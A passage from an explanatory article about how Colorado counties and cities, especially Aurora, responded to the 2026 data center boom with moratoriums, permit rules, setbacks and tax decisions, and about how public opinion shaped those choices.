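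Most of Longmont lies inside Boulder County, but county zoning covers only land outside city limits. A developer limited to 50 kilowatts on one side of the city boundary could therefore propose a project 2,000 times as large on the other. The two governments represent many of the same voters and adopted their policies within about five months of each other, so a large difference in local opinion probably doesn't explain why the policies differ.

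Lochbuie, a small town northeast of Denver, passed a five-year moratorium on data centers, the longest in the state. Mayor Jamie Jeffery wanted "to give all of our residents time to let their voices be heard." Five years is a long time to gather residents' views, and long enough for a developer to build elsewhere, so in effect the town has turned down the current boom.

Colorado's moratoriums are in conservative places as well as liberal ones. Wilson notes that Woodland Park and Monument are both in conservative counties. This fits the polls in which majorities of both parties oppose local data centers.

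Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition argues that a moratorium signals to companies that a place is "closed for business" and that local leaders should work with the industry on reasonable rules instead. A council can adopt a moratorium and work with the industry on rules at the same time, and several say they are doing so. The industry's objection is strongest against the longer pauses, because a company choosing a site this year won't wait until 2028 or 2031 to learn the rules.

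### Places that made room

Weld County, north of Denver, chose permit conditions instead of a moratorium. Its April 2026 ordinance bars data centers from agricultural zones but allows them in industrial ones. Applicants must show that they have water and that a utility has agreed to supply their electricity. The county also limits noise at the property line to 65 decibels, measured on a scale that gives more weight to low-pitched sound than the usual one does. This makes it easier for residents to prove a complaint about a data center's hum than it is under the state's limits.

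Accounts differ on whether Weld County limits the size of data centers. The ordinance, as Watson and Nolan quote it, defines a data center "with no limitation on peak electrical load" and applies a 50-megawatt limit to backup power systems. Wilson writes that the county allows data centers drawing less than 50 megawatts. The quoted text is the better evidence, and under it a developer could apply to build a data center of any size, as long as its backup power systems stay under 50 megawatts.

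In August, Axios' *Colorado communities split on data center boom* reported that Weld County had repeatedly ordered the company Global AI to stop unauthorized construction at a proposed data center near Windsor that could become Colorado's largest.

Logan County's permit rules, in force since February, are more demanding. They require a developer to submit a site plan, study the effects on roads and county services, plan for wildlife and carry liability insurance. The developer must also notify every property owner within a mile and anyone who owns the minerals under the site. The rules also call for sending the plans to the U.S. Department of War, although the county has no active military installation. Watson and Nolan consider the rules ominous for developers and expect other local governments to copy them.

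That may be too gloomy, since Logan County stands to collect a lot of tax from the $15 billion project it expects. A company with a very large project can afford the studies and can at least apply, which it can't currently do in Denver. Long rules probably discourage small developers more than they discourage the huge projects that worry most voters.

Project Taurus is a 50-megawatt AI data center planned for a former computer chip factory on Garden of the Gods Road in Colorado Springs. Opponents appealed its preliminary approval, and by August the project was awaiting a final city council vote. That month, the city also issued new rules requiring developers to cover infrastructure costs, conserve water and limit noise.

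Council members said little about the project in public because a council hearing an appeal over one property acts "quasi-judicially," somewhat like a court, as the Denver Gazette's *Data Center moratoriums take hold along Front Range, but not Colorado Springs* mentions. Its members are supposed to apply the existing code to the evidence at the hearing, and a member who had already taken a side could give the loser grounds to sue. A moratorium, by contrast, is legislation, so council members can adopt one simply because voters want it.

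Douglas County did the most to attract a data center. In August it approved a $19 million tax rebate for one already under construction in Parker. The rebate is hard to justify as a way to attract the project at that stage, though the company may have started work because it expected the money.

### Aurora

Aurora, Denver's large eastern neighbor, has the state's only hyperscale data center, according to Wilson. QTS operates it at a site south of Denver International Airport. The Center Square's *Aurora decides to regulate, but not ban, data centers* reports that a campus under construction beside the airport has a planned capacity of more than 177 megawatts. That would be far smaller than Project Jupiter in New Mexico, but more than twice the size of CoreSite's full plan for Denver.

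On August 10, Aurora council member Amy Wiles proposed a six-month moratorium while the city wrote standards. The council rejected it 6 to 5, with Mayor Mike Coffman breaking the tie, Denver7 reported. It then voted 7 to 4 for a resolution by Curtis Gardner to write the standards without a pause. Wiles, Alison Coombs, Alli Jackson and Ruben Medina voted against the resolution, according to Sentinel Colorado. Five people had voted for the moratorium, so at least one of them also backed Gardner's resolution.

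Supporters and opponents of a moratorium both wanted rules, but disagreed about what should happen before the rules were ready. The case for a moratorium is that local governments generally judge an application by the rules in force when the developer files it, so without a pause, developers can apply under the old rules while the new ones are being written. The case against is that a pause also stops projects that would have met the new standards.

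Aurora's council moved quickly to ban evaporative cooling at future data centers and had done so by September 15, according to Sentinel Colorado's *Aurora bans evaporative cooling at future data centers* (2026). It had decided to pursue the ban in August, before Magellan published its survey on September 13, so the survey wasn't the reason. Members were still divided over setbacks, the minimum distance between a data center and homes.

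Residents near one proposed site cared most about distance. Vantage Data Centers wanted to build a project called Trident in the Windler development in northeast Aurora. Baxtel's *Vantage*, an entry in an industry directory, describes two two-story buildings totaling about 860,000 square feet on 108 acres off East 48th Avenue.

Angry residents complained to the council in late September. One hoped that its members would not be "betrayed by developers and government officials" after they retired (Harford, 2026, *Proposed Trident data center proposal in northeast sparks anger among residents*). A week later Mayor Coffman, whose vote had defeated the August moratorium, sought to stop Trident "regardless of the litigation risk" (Harford, 2026, *Aurora Mayor Coffman seeks to halt Trident data center project*). The city risked a lawsuit because Vantage had already submitted a site plan and could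 argue that the city was changing the rules to block one company.

Mayor Coffman had to cancel a special meeting on October 19 for lack of support, even though his change of mind should have been enough to reverse a 6–5 vote. He now wanted an indefinite moratorium instead of a six-month one. *Mayor Coffman cancels special meeting over Aurora data center moratorium, citing votes* (Harford, 2026) quotes him as calling its passage "unlikely." Some members who would have accepted a short pause in August may have objected to one with no end date.

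Harford (2026), in *Trident data center asks Aurora for pause on new regs, moratorium*, reported on October 22 that Vantage had meanwhile begun looking for another site and had asked the city to hold off on both the moratorium and the new rules. This gave the council a reason to wait, because if Vantage moved voluntarily, residents would get what they wanted and the city would avoid a lawsuit. But neighbors had only the company's word that it was looking, and any delay would leave Trident's application pending.

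Aurora's council rejected a data center moratorium again on October 26. People cheered when resident Gary Zimmerman told the members, "We needed this moratorium and you all failed us" (Harford, 2026, *Aurora lawmakers reject data center moratorium amid resident calls of 'shame'*). Another attempt failed two weeks later, although a ban on tax incentives for data centers advanced the same night. Coombs noted that the council already votes on every such incentive (Harford, 2026, *Aurora data center tax-incentive ban advances amid another failed push*). A ban would still make it harder for a future council to grant one quietly, but it would not help people living near Trident.

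On November 23, the council passed a moratorium through September 2027. The city learned the same night that Vantage had withdrawn its plans. Coffman told residents, "I'm just grateful that the nightmare is over" (Harford, 2026, *Aurora City Council passes data center moratorium through September 2027*).

The moratorium passed after failing at least three times, and the sequence of events fits three explanations, which could all be partly true. Vantage's departure probably helped, if members knew of it before they voted, because it removed the developer most likely to sue. The end date may have won over people who opposed an indefinite halt. Two months of angry meetings may also have swayed members.

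The moratorium didn't stop Microsoft, which had already submitted its application. The company's planned data center, at East 56th Avenue and the E-470 toll road, would cover 1.5 million square feet, about 1.7 times the size of Trident, according to Focal News' unsigned article *Aurora Council Weighs 750-Foot Buffer for Data Centers as Microsoft Project Looms* (2026). Harford also reports, in *Microsoft moves forward with data center amid new Aurora moratorium and regulations* (2026), that the project is going ahead. Supporters of a pause had warned about this in August. Wiles, who says "it feels like history is repeating itself," now hopes to persuade Microsoft to build farther from homes.

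The council next planned to discuss, on December 7, a proposal to prohibit data centers within 750 feet of land zoned for homes. Developers would need special approval to build between 750 feet and half a mile away. Wiles wanted to measure from residential zoning instead of existing houses, so that nobody could build a data center first and have houses built next to it later. Wilson writes that people can sometimes hear data centers from hundreds of feet away, so the 750-foot limit would deal with much of the noise, though perhaps not all.

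Zimmerman, an Aurora resident, uses AI and doesn't oppose data centers in principle. "Distance is what protects us," Zimmerman told Focal News. By Magellan's figures, only about one in eight people who oppose a data center in their neighborhood would accept one elsewhere in Colorado. Zimmerman seems to be one of them, and was also among the most visible opponents in Aurora. People who fight a specific project may be more willing to compromise than the average opponent in a poll, since they have a problem that a developer can solve.

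### Did public opinion drive these decisions?

The Magellan survey can't have caused most of the measures in the table. Nine of the ten local governments had acted before the first respondent got a text on August 26, and only Aurora's moratorium and Boulder County's permanent limit came later. The survey may have reassured officials that their measures were popular, but they must have had other evidence of what residents wanted, such as full council chambers.

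Aurora's council rejected a moratorium on October 26 and again in November, weeks after news outlets had reported Magellan's 82%. If its members knew about that figure, it wasn't enough to persuade a majority of them. Coffman did change sides, but after protests about one particular site. Council members can be swayed more by a few dozen angry residents than by a statewide percentage, which they may reasonably doubt applies to their own city.

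Voters in one county could be much more favorable to data centers than voters statewide without noticeably changing Magellan's result. If Weld County has about 6% of the state's voters, and 60% of them oppose a local data center compared with 82% elsewhere in Colorado, the statewide figure would be only 1.3 points lower than if Weld matched the rest of the state (0.06 × 22).

Still, public opinion in general almost certainly mattered, and politicians could gauge it without a poll. Denver's council acted with strong community support, according to Wilson, and some lawmakers in other states had already lost their seats over data centers. Public opinion explains much less about why Longmont chose a 100-megawatt cap, Lochbuie a five-year pause and Boulder County a 50-kilowatt limit. It seems to have pushed officials to act, while local law, the available land and the projects already proposed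 determined what they did.

Local officials who accommodated data centers did not necessarily ignore the public. Logan County's many permit conditions show that residents had plenty of concerns. In Colorado Springs, council members hearing an appeal were supposed to set public opinion aside. The Douglas County rebate is harder to reconcile with Magellan's results, since so few voters thought the economic benefits were worth it.

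Data centers also came up in the 2026 race for governor. Phil Weiser, the Democratic nominee and a heavy favorite as of August, opposed a statewide ban. He wanted data centers to disclose their water and energy use, and he wanted developers to protect other utility customers and help bring new clean energy onto the grid. Senate Bill 102 had similar aims. Weiser's position doesn't necessarily conflict with the 55% in Magellan's survey, because the survey asked what local governments should do, and a governor can oppose a state ban while letting cities adopt their own.

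### Plans for 2027

Kipp and Brown intend to introduce another data center bill in the session beginning in January 2027, but as of August they hadn't decided what it would contain. Brown respects local moratoriums but thinks they show the need for "some kind of floor from the state," because they all expire. The Denver Gazette reports that environmental and consumer groups have also promised to return. The coalition extends beyond environmentalists. AARP Colorado, which lobbies for older residents, had backed Senate Bill 102 as fairer to residential ratepayers.

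They will face the same disagreement over tax breaks. It may now be harder to resolve, because opponents of data centers have since won moratoriums in several places without giving the industry anything in return. But the industry now has more reason to want a state law, especially one that would replace ten different local policies with a single set of rules.

Local governments can't easily wait to see what the state does. Colorado's regular legislative sessions run into May, but Larimer County's moratorium ends in February, Jefferson County's in March and Denver's on May 21. A Denver working group of residents, utilities, unions, companies and advocates is due to recommend rules by then, but the city council doesn't plan to take up the resulting package until the summer. Unless the council extends the moratorium or moves faster, Denver could spend several weeks accepting applications under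 its old rules, as Aurora accepted Microsoft's.
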